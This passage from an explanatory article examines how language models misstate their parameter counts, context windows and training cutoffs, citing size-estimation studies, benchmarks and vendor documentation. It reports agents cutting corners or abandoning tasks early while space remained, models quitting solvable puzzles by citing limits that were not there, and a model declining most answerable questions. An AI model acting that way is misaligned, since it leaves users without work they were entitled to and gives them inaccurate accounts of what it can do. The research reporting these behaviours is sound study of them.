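Only the Llama 4 Scout entry gives an active count instead of a total. The figure appears in the model's full name, Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E, where 16E means 16 experts. The Mixtral entry also seems to come from a name, but it matches neither the total nor the active count. The Command R+ entry is the count for another Cohere model.

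A correct active count can still mislead in this column, because the table lists total parameters for the other mixture-of-experts models, such as 1 trillion for Kimi K2 and 355 billion for GLM-4.5. Sorting the table by size would put Llama 4 Scout below Google's Gemma 3 27B, although Scout has four times as many parameters. The mistakes do not affect the dates that Pęzik and colleagues measured.

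The table gives a parameter count for only one of its 15 closed models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and lists "N/A" for the other 14. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It could have 175 billion parameters, like the earlier GPT-3, or it could be a much smaller model trained to be cheap to run. If GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 175 billion as its own size, a user who searched for confirmation could find that figure in a research paper and reasonably conclude that the model's answer was correct. But the figure in both places could come from an old association between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

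### Estimating size from obscure facts

Outsiders have tried to estimate the size of closed models from their behaviour. They usually start from the price and speed of the service and work back to the size of model the hardware could be running. According to Li, these estimates can be off by a factor of two or more, because outsiders don't know which hardware the company uses or how efficiently it runs.

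Li's alternative is to measure how many facts a model has memorised. A model can solve a maths problem by reasoning, but it can't deduce the year a small museum opened, so it has to store the year in its parameters. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about 9 bits. Earlier research found that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so each such year needs at least two to five parameters. Nobody can test everything a model knows, so Li used a sample of questions and compared the scores with those of models whose size is public.

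The 1,400 questions form seven tiers of 200, from well known to extremely obscure. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Norway. The fifth includes one about the year the town of Eliot in Maine was founded (1810), and the seventh includes one about which country contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill (Canada). Li sorted most of the questions with six reference models of increasing size. For example, a question went into the third tier if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. Questions that no reference model could answer went into the seventh.

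In the first version, a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 1. Some questions about computer scientists also allowed half a point for a partial answer. Li averaged the points within each tier and then averaged the seven tier scores to get an overall score, *A*. Across 89 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the scores fell close to the line

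*A* = 0.147 × log₁₀(*N*) + 0.132,

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. In other words, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 15 percentage points higher.

To estimate the size of a closed model, Li read the line in the other direction. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that now has successors, scored 71.9%, so

log₁₀(*N*) = (0.719 − 0.132) / 0.147 ≈ 3.99,

which makes *N* about 9,800 billion. With unrounded values, Li got 9.7 trillion, and a 90% prediction interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

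Li tested the method by leaving out each open-weight model in turn, fitting the line to the rest and using it to predict the size of the omitted model. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.59 of the true value, and 88% were within a factor of three. Some were much worse. The prediction for Llama 4 Scout was about 18 billion parameters, a sixth of its real total, which Li attributes to the model's tendency to decline questions. Nemotron-70B, a version of Llama that NVIDIA had trained further, was predicted to have about 490 billion, seven times its real size.

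The estimated parameter count grows exponentially with the score, so one extra percentage point raises the estimate by 17%, and ten points multiply it by almost five. The choice of scoring rules can easily shift a model's score by that much.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The 9.7 trillion figure spread quickly on social media. Two researchers signing as Benjamin and Lawrence then reran Li's published code and found two important problems.

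One problem was that the paper stated that a model could score below zero in a tier if it gave many wrong answers, but the code raised every negative tier score to zero. This mostly helped small models, which tend to guess. Models under 1 billion parameters scored about 0.05 with the floor and about −0.39 without it, while models above 500 billion only fell from 0.57 to 0.51. Removing the floor makes the line relating score to size much steeper, so a given lead in score corresponds to a smaller difference in size.

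In a later version of Li's paper, a tenfold increase in size adds 16.5 points with the floor and 29.5 points without it. A closed model that scores 10 points above the largest open-weight model would therefore be estimated at four times that model's size with the floor, but only about twice its size without it.

The other problem was the questions, 131 of which (9.4%) Benjamin and Lawrence flagged as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about computer scientists used a name that at least two established researchers share. For a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. The database researcher Dan Suciu was listed under programming languages, so a model that correctly answered "databases" would have lost a point.

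After removing the floor and the flagged questions, they got about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. They presented this as evidence that the method depends too heavily on such choices, not as the model's true size. They also confirmed that, among open-weight models, recall of obscure facts rises steadily with size.

A further recalculation fitted the line only to mixture-of-experts models, since GPT-5.5 is probably one. The estimates ranged from 2.6 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the penalty and the floor. In a revised version of the paper, Li corrected many of the questions and dropped the penalty, so a wrong answer now scores zero, the same as "I don't know". No tier score can be negative now, so the floor makes no difference. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval of about 1.5 to 15 trillion.

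| Estimate for GPT-5.5 | Points for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | −1 | Raised to zero | 9.7 trillion |
| Benjamin and Lawrence | −1 | Kept | 1.5 trillion |
| Mixture-of-experts models only | 0, −0.5 or −1 | Both ways | 2.6 to 10.4 trillion |
| Li, revised version | 0 | None possible | 4.7 trillion |

Checking which rules best predict the sizes of open-weight models gives some support to the higher estimates, because the line fits less well without the floor. But the check does not settle which penalty to use. With the floor in place, penalties from 0 to 2 points all fit about equally well, yet the choice changes the estimates for some closed models by a factor of two or three. The largest model used to fit the line has 1.6 trillion parameters, and only a handful have 1 trillion or more. Nobody has checked whether the line stays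 straight up to 5 or 10 trillion.

The method also has trouble distinguishing a lack of knowledge from a refusal to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the fifth tier, it declined 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older model. On the revised line, that gap would imply that Sonnet 4 is less than a twentieth of its predecessor's size. Li attributes most of the gap to caution, which is more believable than such a large reduction in size.

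Penalizing wrong answers raises the size estimates for cautious models and lowers them for models that guess. In the revised analysis, the estimate for GPT-4.1 without a penalty is 2.2 trillion parameters, four times the 538 billion for Claude Opus 4.7. When a wrong answer loses one point, both estimates are 1.2 trillion, so whether GPT-4.1 appears larger depends on how the tester treats guessing.

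### Lower bounds from famous books

Nikolić uses well-known texts instead of obscure facts and tries to estimate only a model's minimum size. Nearly every large model was trained on many copies of *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution, so differences in how well models reproduce them should mostly reflect capacity. Nikolić chose 37 such texts and had each model predict the next word after fragments of 4 to 24 tokens. These tests, together with a comparison against four little-known texts, produced 444 accuracy scores per model.

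Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, reduces these scores to the single number that best separates the models. Nikolić fitted a curve linking this number to the sizes of 19 dense open-weight models. When each model was left out of the fit in turn, its predicted size was within a factor of two of its true size, so half the predicted size serves as a lower bound. If a closed model has memorized the texts significantly better than a dense model of known size, it is probably at least as large, which gives a second lower bound. Nikolić reports the higher of the two.

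The lower bounds are 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 111 billion for GPT-5.4 and 9 billion for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They can be far too low. The method gives a minimum of 111 billion for MiMo-V2-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model from Xiaomi with 1 trillion parameters. Direct comparison can't give a bound above 405 billion, because the largest dense model in the set has that many parameters.

Nikolić also tested the method on 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size and reports that no lower bound was too high. But the list wrongly gives WizardLM-2 8x22B 176 billion parameters, which is 8 times 22. Microsoft built that model on Mixtral 8x22B, so its true total is about 141 billion. Nikolić's lower bound of 151 billion is therefore too high for this model, but it appeared correct because the listed size was wrong.

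Li's first version and Nikolić's curve both put Claude Opus 4.6 at about five times the size of GPT-5.4, but they disagree on GPT-4.1. Li puts it at about twice the size of GPT-5.4, while Nikolić's curve puts it at three-quarters.

### Checking a model's own figure

The estimates can at most make some of a closed model's answers about its size unlikely. If Claude Opus 4.6 gave its size as 175 billion parameters, the figure would be less than half of Nikolić's lower bound, and there would be good reason to think the model was repeating GPT-3's figure. The lower bound for GPT-5.4 is 111 billion, so it is not evidence against the same answer from that model.

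The estimates are too imprecise to confirm a specific figure. If GPT-5.5 said it had 2 trillion parameters, that number would fall within Li's revised interval, but so would 5 trillion or 14 trillion. The interval is proportionally as wide as the range Claude gave the learner on the forum, but Li published the questions and the calculation, so others could find the mistakes.

These estimates will also become part of the written record. A later OpenAI model could learn the figure of 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and repeat it without mentioning that it was an outsider's estimate or that Li has since halved it.

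## Context windows

Most developers publish their models' context windows, including those of closed models, so readers can check a model's answer about its window more easily than one about its parameter count. But "How much text can you take in?" could refer to the length the model supports, the limit set by the service or the tokens left in the conversation.

The supported length is the most text the model can process at once. The served limit is the most that a provider or product accepts, which can be lower. The tokens left are the served limit minus everything already in the conversation. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists what takes up space: the system prompt, all messages, images and documents, the descriptions of any tools, and the model's own output, including its reasoning. Users of a chat product don't see all of this, so they can't work out the remaining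 space from the text on their screen.

Suppose a programmer was using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025 with Anthropic's standard settings, and the conversation had reached 35,000 tokens.

| Quantity | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Supported length | At least 1,000,000 |
| Served limit | 200,000 |
| Tokens left | 165,000 |

If the programmer asked about the context window because they wanted to add a 180,000-token document, "200,000 tokens" would be correct, but the document would not fit.

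### One model with several limits

The served limit can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025) describes a fivefold increase for a model that customers were already using. The programmer Willison (2025) noted that the longer window was at first available only to customers who had purchased at least $400 in credits, and that the input price doubled from $3 to $6 per million tokens for prompts longer than 200,000 tokens.

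Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, a documentation page from 2025, lists three limits for Claude Sonnet 4.5: one for ordinary API customers, one for the enterprise version of Claude's chat product and one for customers in a test programme. Anthropic has since withdrawn the longest window from this model.

| Service | Served limit for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|
| API, standard, 2025 | 200,000 |
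| Enterprise chat product, 2025 | 500,000 |
| API, test programme, 2025 | 1,000,000 |
| API, late 2026 | 200,000 |

No single number stored in the model's parameters could be right for every row. An eligible customer could raise the limit from 200,000 tokens to 1,000,000 by adding a line to the request, which still named the same model. A developer can teach a model its supported length in post-training, as it could the parameter count. But the served limit depends on the request, so the model needs to receive it in the input, for example in the system prompt.

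Reaching the limit doesn't give the model any information about it either. Software on the server checks the prompt's length, and if it exceeds the limit, Anthropic's API returns an error to the customer's program instead of a reply. If the window fills up while a recent Claude model is writing, the API ends the reply and reports the reason to the program, not to the model.

Companies that build products on a model can set lower limits. In August 2025, a user of the programming tool Cursor selected the option "claude-4-sonnet-1m", but the usage display showed a limit of 300,000 tokens. In a bug report, *`claude-4-sonnet-1m` is only 300k?*, the user asked whether Anthropic or Cursor had made the change. If Sonnet 4 had told this user that its window was 1 million tokens, its answer would have matched Anthropic's announcement and the option's name, but not the limit in the product.

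Sometimes only the developer can use a model's full context window. Willison quotes an Anthropic statement that three earlier models could accept more than 1 million tokens, and that the company might offer this to "select customers". If a user of one of those models had tested a claim of 1 million tokens by sending a very long prompt, they would have received an error, even though the claim was true of the model.

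### Marking a stated maximum

There are few good records of models misstating their maximum context window. Researchers have mostly tested whether models can estimate how many tokens have been used so far or how many a task will need. A user's report that a chatbot gave the wrong maximum is hard to check unless it includes the exact model, the service and the date.

In September 2025, for example, if Sonnet 4 had said its context window was 200,000 tokens, it would have been right for most API customers and wrong for those using the longer window. A newer Claude model could easily give the old figure because many web pages about earlier Claude models contain it, but that cause is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

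As well as looking up the limit, a programmer can measure a prompt with Anthropic's token-counting service before sending it.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the end of its window

In the best-known case of a model getting its context wrong, the model misjudged how many tokens it had left, which affected what it did as well as what it wrote. Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a code editor. Each step adds text to the context, so long tasks can fill the window.

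Cognition wrote in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions as it neared what it took to be its limit. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, for Fortune, that it sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished when plenty of space remained. Cognition wrote that the model "consistently underestimates how many tokens it has left" and that its wrong estimates were very precise. The company called this behaviour "context anxiety", but the name is not evidence that the model felt anything.

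Cognition solved this by turning on the million-token window but capping Devin's use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally. If Devin had used 150,000 tokens, the standard window would have left 50,000. With the longer window, the model would appear to have 850,000 left, although Cognition's software would still stop it after another 50,000. The model worked better with a less accurate estimate of its remaining space. If a user had asked for its context window, it might well have answered 1 million tokens, five times Devin's limit.

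This was a company's observation of its own product, not a controlled experiment. In *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, Marcu (2025) wrote that Cognition had been testing Sonnet 4.5 internally for a few days. Marcu also reported that the model improved Devin's planning performance by 18%, so it was better overall than its predecessor despite its tendency to rush.

Anthropic saw the same behaviour. In an engineering post about long coding tasks, it compared two ways to free up space in the context. Compaction replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary, and the same agent carries on. A reset clears the context and starts a new agent with written notes on the work so far. Compaction alone was not enough to make Sonnet 4.5 work well on long tasks, so Anthropic used resets. If the model had been responding only to the actual amount of space left, compaction should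 have helped more.

The behaviour seems to have faded in later models. The same post reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed" it, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the behaviour as gone and the resets as "dead weight". Neither post gives a measured rate. Anthropic doesn't explain the improvement, which could have come from different training or from what the two models are told about how much context they have left.

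### Giving up on a puzzle

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied context anxiety under controlled conditions by giving six models 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks need 4,095 moves. All the solutions fit within the models' token limits.

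Several other language models checked each attempt for statements that the task was too long or exceeded the model's capacity. Igbinedion and colleagues then separated failures in which a model gave up for this reason from those in which it tried and answered incorrectly.

| Model | Failures in which the model gave up citing its limits |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
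| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that made context anxiety famous, was one of the least affected. This suggests that the problem was neither new in Sonnet 4.5 nor specific to Claude. It doesn't refute Cognition's report, because the puzzle takes a single reply, while Devin's tasks can take hundreds of steps.

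Accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in attempts with such statements, after allowing for differences between models and in the number of disks. When these attempts succeeded, the answers were 54% longer.

After each attempt, Igbinedion and colleagues asked the model how many tokens the solution had needed. The estimates were about 24% too high in attempts with signs of context anxiety and 19% too low in the others. The researchers argue that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens the task needs. This explanation is uncertain because the question came after the attempt, and a model that has just written that a task is too long may give a high estimate to match.

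They also trained a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, on successful solutions that contained no such statements. When they trained it only on puzzles with even numbers of disks, signs of context anxiety on five-disk puzzles fell from 28% of attempts to 12%. The training gave the model no new information about its context window, so a model can become less likely to give up early without learning its actual limit.

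### Estimating the tokens so far

A model has a better chance of estimating the length of a conversation than its own parameter count, because a longer conversation gives the network more tokens to process, and the network receives information about their order. It could in principle learn to turn that information into a rough token count.

Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, tested how accurately three models could report the number of tokens in their context. They did this because they were building agents that edit their own context and have to detect when it is getting full. They gave each model the same 50 inputs of different lengths, asked for the token count and compared the answers with the counts reported by the companies that ran the models.

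For longer inputs, the estimates clustered around certain values, such as 6,200, 9,800 and 10,400 tokens. If the models were really counting, their answers would be spread out like the true lengths. Shao and colleagues suggest that the models may be repeating token counts they often saw in training, which would make these estimates similar to a guess of 7 or 70 billion parameters. Users could easily trust an answer of 9,800 too much, because it looks more like a measurement than "about 10,000" does. Cognition noticed that Sonnet 4.5's estimates were also precise but wrong.

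Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimates of the tokens used tended to be too low, while GPT-5.4's came closest to the true lengths. Low estimates overstate the space left, which is the opposite of the error Cognition reported for Sonnet 4.5. The tests differ too much to show whether the opposite errors come from the change of model or from using a single prompt instead of a long coding session.

In other rounds, Shao and colleagues inserted a correct token count 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the input. The estimates improved, and later counts helped more. Much of this is because the inserted count leaves fewer tokens to estimate, which reduces the error even if the model is no better at counting. Suppose a model's estimates are always 20% too low. For an input of 12,000 tokens, it would answer 9,600, an error of 2,400. If the input includes the correct count of 9,000 at the 75% mark, the model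 only has to estimate the last 3,000, and the error falls to 600.

*TASE* (2025), a set of tests in several languages, found that models struggled at much shorter lengths. It tested whether they could count the tokens in a text and write texts of a requested length. Accuracy fell sharply as the texts got longer, and some models that did well on requests for fewer than 25 words quickly got worse above that. One model remained accurate up to about 250, so training or design can improve this skill, but 250 tokens is about a thousandth of a 200,000-token window.

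### Giving the model a running count

Software can count the tokens and tell the model how many remain. Anthropic introduced this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "context awareness". Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes the feature as tracking the available tokens throughout a conversation. At the start, the API adds a line to the system prompt with the total budget, such as 200,000 tokens. After each tool call, it adds another line with the number of tokens used and remaining. Anthropic also trained the model to use these numbers, and compares a model without them to a contestant on a cooking show with no clock.

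This should have prevented the underestimates that Cognition saw, since Devin calls tools all the time. Perhaps Sonnet 4.5 misjudged how much context it used between updates, or the updates did not reach it in Devin's set-up. It may also have had the right number and still acted as though it had less space. Cognition's fix fits all three explanations, because the larger total would have made the shortage seem less urgent.

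Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from some models. An earlier 2026 version of Anthropic's *Context windows* listed four models that received the counts, including Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, with budgets of 1 million tokens. According to the current version, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive them. Claude Fable 5.2 therefore has no automatic count from Anthropic's API to repeat when someone asks how many tokens it has left.

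For newer models, developers can set a budget for a single task instead. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives the example of an agent that has 100,000 tokens to check a program for security problems. The budget covers the model's reasoning, text and tool calls, as well as the results the tools return.

| Step | New tokens | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| Claude plans and calls a tool | 5,000 | 95,000 |
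| Claude reads the result and calls another tool | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| Claude reads the second result and writes a report | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The customer's program resends the whole conversation at each step, but the countdown includes only what is new. Anthropic's minimum budget is 20,000 tokens. The model can exceed its budget, which is guidance that the API doesn't enforce.

Task budgets make questions about remaining space even more ambiguous. At the end of this example, the model has 81,000 tokens left in its budget, but a context window of 1 million would still have room for about 980,000. A model that answers "81,000 tokens" is giving a real number from its input, but a user who wants to add a long document could wrongly conclude that it won't fit in the context window.

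Other developers have used similar counters. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes Budget Tracker, an add-on that shows an agent how many calls it has made to each tool and how many remain. It works through the prompt and needs no extra training. Shao and colleagues show their agents a running token count, though they consider this a temporary aid until models can track their context better or look up the count themselves.

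### Errors that a counter leaves in place

A counter can be wrong if the software that writes it lacks a record of every limit or every token. Under Cognition's arrangement, a count from Anthropic's API would have been based on 1 million tokens, because the cap of 200,000 was recorded only in Cognition's software. With task budgets, if a customer's program shortens the conversation to save space, Anthropic's server has no record of the tokens that the removed part used. A customer who has spent 45,000 tokens of a 128,000-token budget then has to report that 83,000 remain, or the countdown starts again from 128,000.

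The count can also be out of date, because the context awareness feature updates it only after tool calls. A user who pastes in a long document and immediately asks how much space is left gets an estimate based on the old count. This is much like the test by Shao and colleagues in which a hint appears early in the input.

Even with a correct and current count, a model can misjudge how much the rest of a task will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models working on four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, information searches, software repairs and warehouse management. They replayed each recording up to a certain step and showed the model what it had used so far, so it did not have to estimate this from memory. They then asked it for a range for the remaining usage. The model could also answer that the task was impossible.

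In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. On the three tasks measured in tokens, the best result came from Claude Opus 4.7 on the box puzzle, where its estimated range contained the true amount 46% of the time in successful runs. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged the task possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

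These underestimates are consistent with *Lost in Context*, in which Igbinedion and colleagues found overestimates only in attempts with signs of context anxiety. In the other attempts, the models also guessed too low. An agent that underestimates how many tokens a task will take is likely to run out, while one that overestimates may stop too soon. An agent can make either mistake even if it knows exactly how many tokens it has already used.

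Rough forecasts can still be useful. Lin and colleagues stopped agents that had declared their task impossible, which saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training a smaller model to make better forecasts helped it recognise impossible tasks, but its predicted ranges still contained the true remaining token use at most 47% of the time.

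## Training cutoff dates

Researchers have compared models' self-descriptions with published values more fully for training cutoffs than for any other specification. Pęzik and colleagues list up to three dates for each of 35 models: the cutoff its developer declares, the cutoff the model gives when asked, and a cutoff they measured by testing the model's knowledge of the news. Their table also contains several wrong parameter counts.

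### Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

The measured dates come from LLMLagBench, a set of 1,713 questions about events that nobody could have predicted. Pęzik and colleagues collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had DeepSeek-V3 draft about 8,400 questions from them, and checked the drafts by hand. A question about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death met their standard, but one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 did not, because the holiday is always on 5 May.

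Each model was instructed to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. DeepSeek-V3 then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 against a reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators.

A model should score well on events before the end of its training data and badly on later ones. To find the drop, the researchers used an algorithm called PELT, which puts the scores in date order and divides them into segments. It looks for the division with the lowest value of

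total cost of the segments + *β* × number of changepoints.

A changepoint is a boundary between two segments, and *β* is a penalty that keeps the algorithm from splitting at every small change in the scores. Suppose six answers score 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the error is the sum of the squared distances between each score and its segment's average. A single segment has an average of 1 and an error of 6. Splitting it in the middle reduces the error to 0 but adds one penalty, so the algorithm splits if *β* is less than 6. The algorithm can find several drops in the same model's scores.

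Grok 4, from xAI, averaged about 1.7 points until late 2024. The algorithm placed changepoints at 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025. Grok 4 declined 6.5% of questions before the first date and 77% after the second.

Some changepoints may come from the test itself. Twelve models from nine companies have their first drop in February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that early drops like these mark separate stages of training, but nine companies are unlikely to have all cut back their data in the same month. Harder questions from that month onwards would also explain the shared date, as would a change in the web text that all nine companies use.

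If a developer trains a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, the model's scores will drop at that date even if it knows about later events. GPT-4o declined 99% of the questions about events after its changepoint.

### Three dates side by side

These seven models show the range of results. Where the measured column has two dates, the algorithm found two drops.

| Model | Declared | Self-reported | Measured |
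|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| GPT-4o mini | Oct 2023 | Oct 2021 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 |

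The text of the paper gives Grok 4's answer as November 2023, but the table gives it as October 2023. Both dates are about a year too early.

Of the 35 models, 23 have a declared cutoff date. In the full table, 6 of these gave the declared month, 17 gave an earlier date and none gave a later one. The six matches are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and four Llama models. The errors range from one month for Cohere's Command A to 34 months for the two gpt-oss models. A user who judged the gpt-oss models' age by their answers would think they were almost three years older than they are.

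One of the 23 declared dates, Kimi K2's, is doubtful because it comes from another company's website, not from Moonshot AI. Without it, the count is 6 matches and 16 early dates.

If wrong answers were equally likely to be early or late, the chance of all 17 being early would be 1 in 131,072. The real odds are less extreme because models from the same company tend to make the same mistake. For example, both Gemma 3 models gave 9 November 2023, and both gpt-oss models gave September 2021.

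The pattern is weaker when self-reports are compared with measured dates. Of the self-reports, 21 are earlier than the model's last changepoint, 3 match it and 9 are later. (One model gave only a year, and another had no changepoint.) The nine later ones include all four Llama models. Llama 3.1 70B gives the date that Meta declares, but its knowledge of the news seems to end three months earlier.

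In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, a smaller comparison from October 2026, Qian, Wang and colleagues asked four models for their training cutoffs, and one gave a late date. They also tested the models on dated facts about US inflation, interest rates and share prices. In one version of the test, each possible value appeared twice, once labelled as known and once as a guess, so the model's choice also showed whether it claimed to know the fact.

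They placed the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above

*C* + ½ (*B* − *C*),

where *B* is its accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 and *C* is the accuracy expected from chance, about 27%. A model that got 87% of the older facts right would have a threshold of 57%. They found the end of its claims in a similar way, as the last quarter in which it claimed to know facts at least half as often as in 2015 to 2020.

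| Model | Declared | Self-reported | Claims end | Knowledge ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sep 2024 | Oct 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not public | Jul 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Q2 2023 | Q1 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Q1 2023 | Q2 2021 |

GPT-5's answer is slightly later than the cutoff date OpenAI declares, 30 September 2024. Newer models may be better at this question, but one model is too few to tell. The live leaderboard of Pęzik and colleagues now includes GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but it lists no self-reported dates for them.

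### Why the wrong dates are early

A model that has to guess its training cutoff will probably give a date that is too early, partly because its training text contains many cutoff dates of earlier models and hardly any later than its own.

The large amount of old text in the training data could also make a model's answer too early. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested something close to this with OLMo 2, whose training data is public. The year that most often followed the word "In" was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second, although the data ran to 2023. When they asked the pretrained models for the current year, the average answers fell between 2011 and 2016.

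After fine-tuning on example conversations in which 2023 was the most common year, the models instead gave 2023 every time. A small OLMo 2 model trained on the same conversations, with 200 added to every year, gave the current year as 2223. These experiments did not include questions about cutoffs, but if cutoff answers work the same way, a few thousand dates in the post-training data matter more than all the old pretraining text, and an old date in that data could easily carry over into a new model.

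The same experiments suggest that models contain more accurate information about their cutoffs than they give when asked. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave pretrained models the start of a sentence, such as "In 2019 there", and compared the probability of a past-tense verb ("was") with that of a present or future one ("is", "will"). Across 13 models, the first year in which the past tense became less likely was within about 10 months of the true cutoff, on average. It was too early for eight models, right for four and too late for one.

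Another possible cause is that people continue to write about events long after they happen. The last few months before a cutoff are thinly covered in the training data because the later articles, summaries and encyclopedia entries don't exist yet. Claude Opus 4.5 is a clear example on the leaderboard of Pęzik and colleagues, which lists its declared cutoff as August 2025. The model averaged 1.50 points on events from December 2024, 1.09 on those from January 2025, 0.62 for February, 0.21 for March and zero by June.

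A model that estimated its cutoff from the period its knowledge covers well would give a date some months too early. That could explain a nine-month error like Claude Sonnet 4's, but not gpt-oss-120b's 34-month error, because that model's measured knowledge extends to September 2023, two years past the date it gave.

Copying from older assistants is a more convincing explanation for the largest errors. The declared cutoff is September 2021 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and October 2023 for GPT-4o. Nine of the other 33 models in the table, from seven developers including xAI, Amazon and DeepSeek, gave one of these two months, although Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave 2023 as an alternative. Copied ChatGPT conversations in the training data would produce this pattern, just as they can lead a model to call itself ChatGPT.

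The shared dates do not prove copying. OpenAI could have reused its own old examples when it trained gpt-oss, and some models might have guessed October 2023.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that training for caution may explain why gpt-oss-120b gives an early cutoff date. Some models do understate their knowledge. In tests by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 76% of the facts correctly but claimed to know only 38%, and it was right about 61% of the facts it said it did not know. Yet GPT-5 was almost exactly right about its cutoff, so a model can understate its knowledge of individual facts without giving an early cutoff date.

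### Dates supplied in the prompt

A model may give the right cutoff because its input contains the date. Software wraps each conversation with a Llama model in standard text called a template. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), a study of how the date in a prompt affects test results, found that this template includes the fixed line "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" directly above the current date. Three of the four Llama models in the LLMLagBench table gave December 2023 as their cutoff.

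Software that runs a model usually applies the template automatically, so a tester can include this line without meaning to. Pęzik and colleagues do not report how they worded the question about cutoffs or whether the models received a template or system prompt. The Llama matches could therefore come from training or from a line in the prompt.

The cutoff line does seem to affect how Llama models answer. *The Date You Didn't Set* changed the current date in the template and found that some dates made two small Llama models decline ordinary test questions or object to the date. In the 18 cases where accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points, between 11% and 52% of the answers contained a refusal or a doubt about the date. An analysis of Llama 3.2 3B found that the cutoff line contributed to the effect.

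The results from Qian and colleagues also suggest that Llama 3.3 70B doesn't infer its cutoff from the facts it learned. It gives December 2023 when asked directly, but it mostly stops claiming to know facts dated after the first quarter of that year. Either reading the date from the template or memorising it in post-training would explain the mismatch.

The templates for gpt-oss and some Mistral models also have a cutoff line. The line for gpt-oss-120b gives a date in mid-2024, but the model answered September 2021, so either the line was missing from its prompt or the model didn't use it. The Mistral line complicates the case for copying, because Ministral 8B, one of the nine models that gave an OpenAI date, could have taken October 2023 from its own template.

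Models differ in how much they rely on a date in the prompt. When van Adrichem and colleagues varied the current year given in the system prompt, three Qwen3.5 models repeated it for all 351 years tested, while Gemma 3 27B did so for only 30% of them. A small OLMo 2 model trained to use such prompts stated the prompt's year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the prompt only 1.7% of the time.

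*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of GPT-4o repeating a false cutoff from a system prompt as its own. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff and said it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When a system prompt stated that its cutoff was November 2023, it referred to its "last update in November 2023" and described the meeting on 15 November. It may have known about the meeting all along, or it may have guessed the date from reports in October that a visit was planned.

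Changing the month in Llama's template in the same way would show whether the model had learned its cutoff or was copying the line.

### What a declared date leaves out

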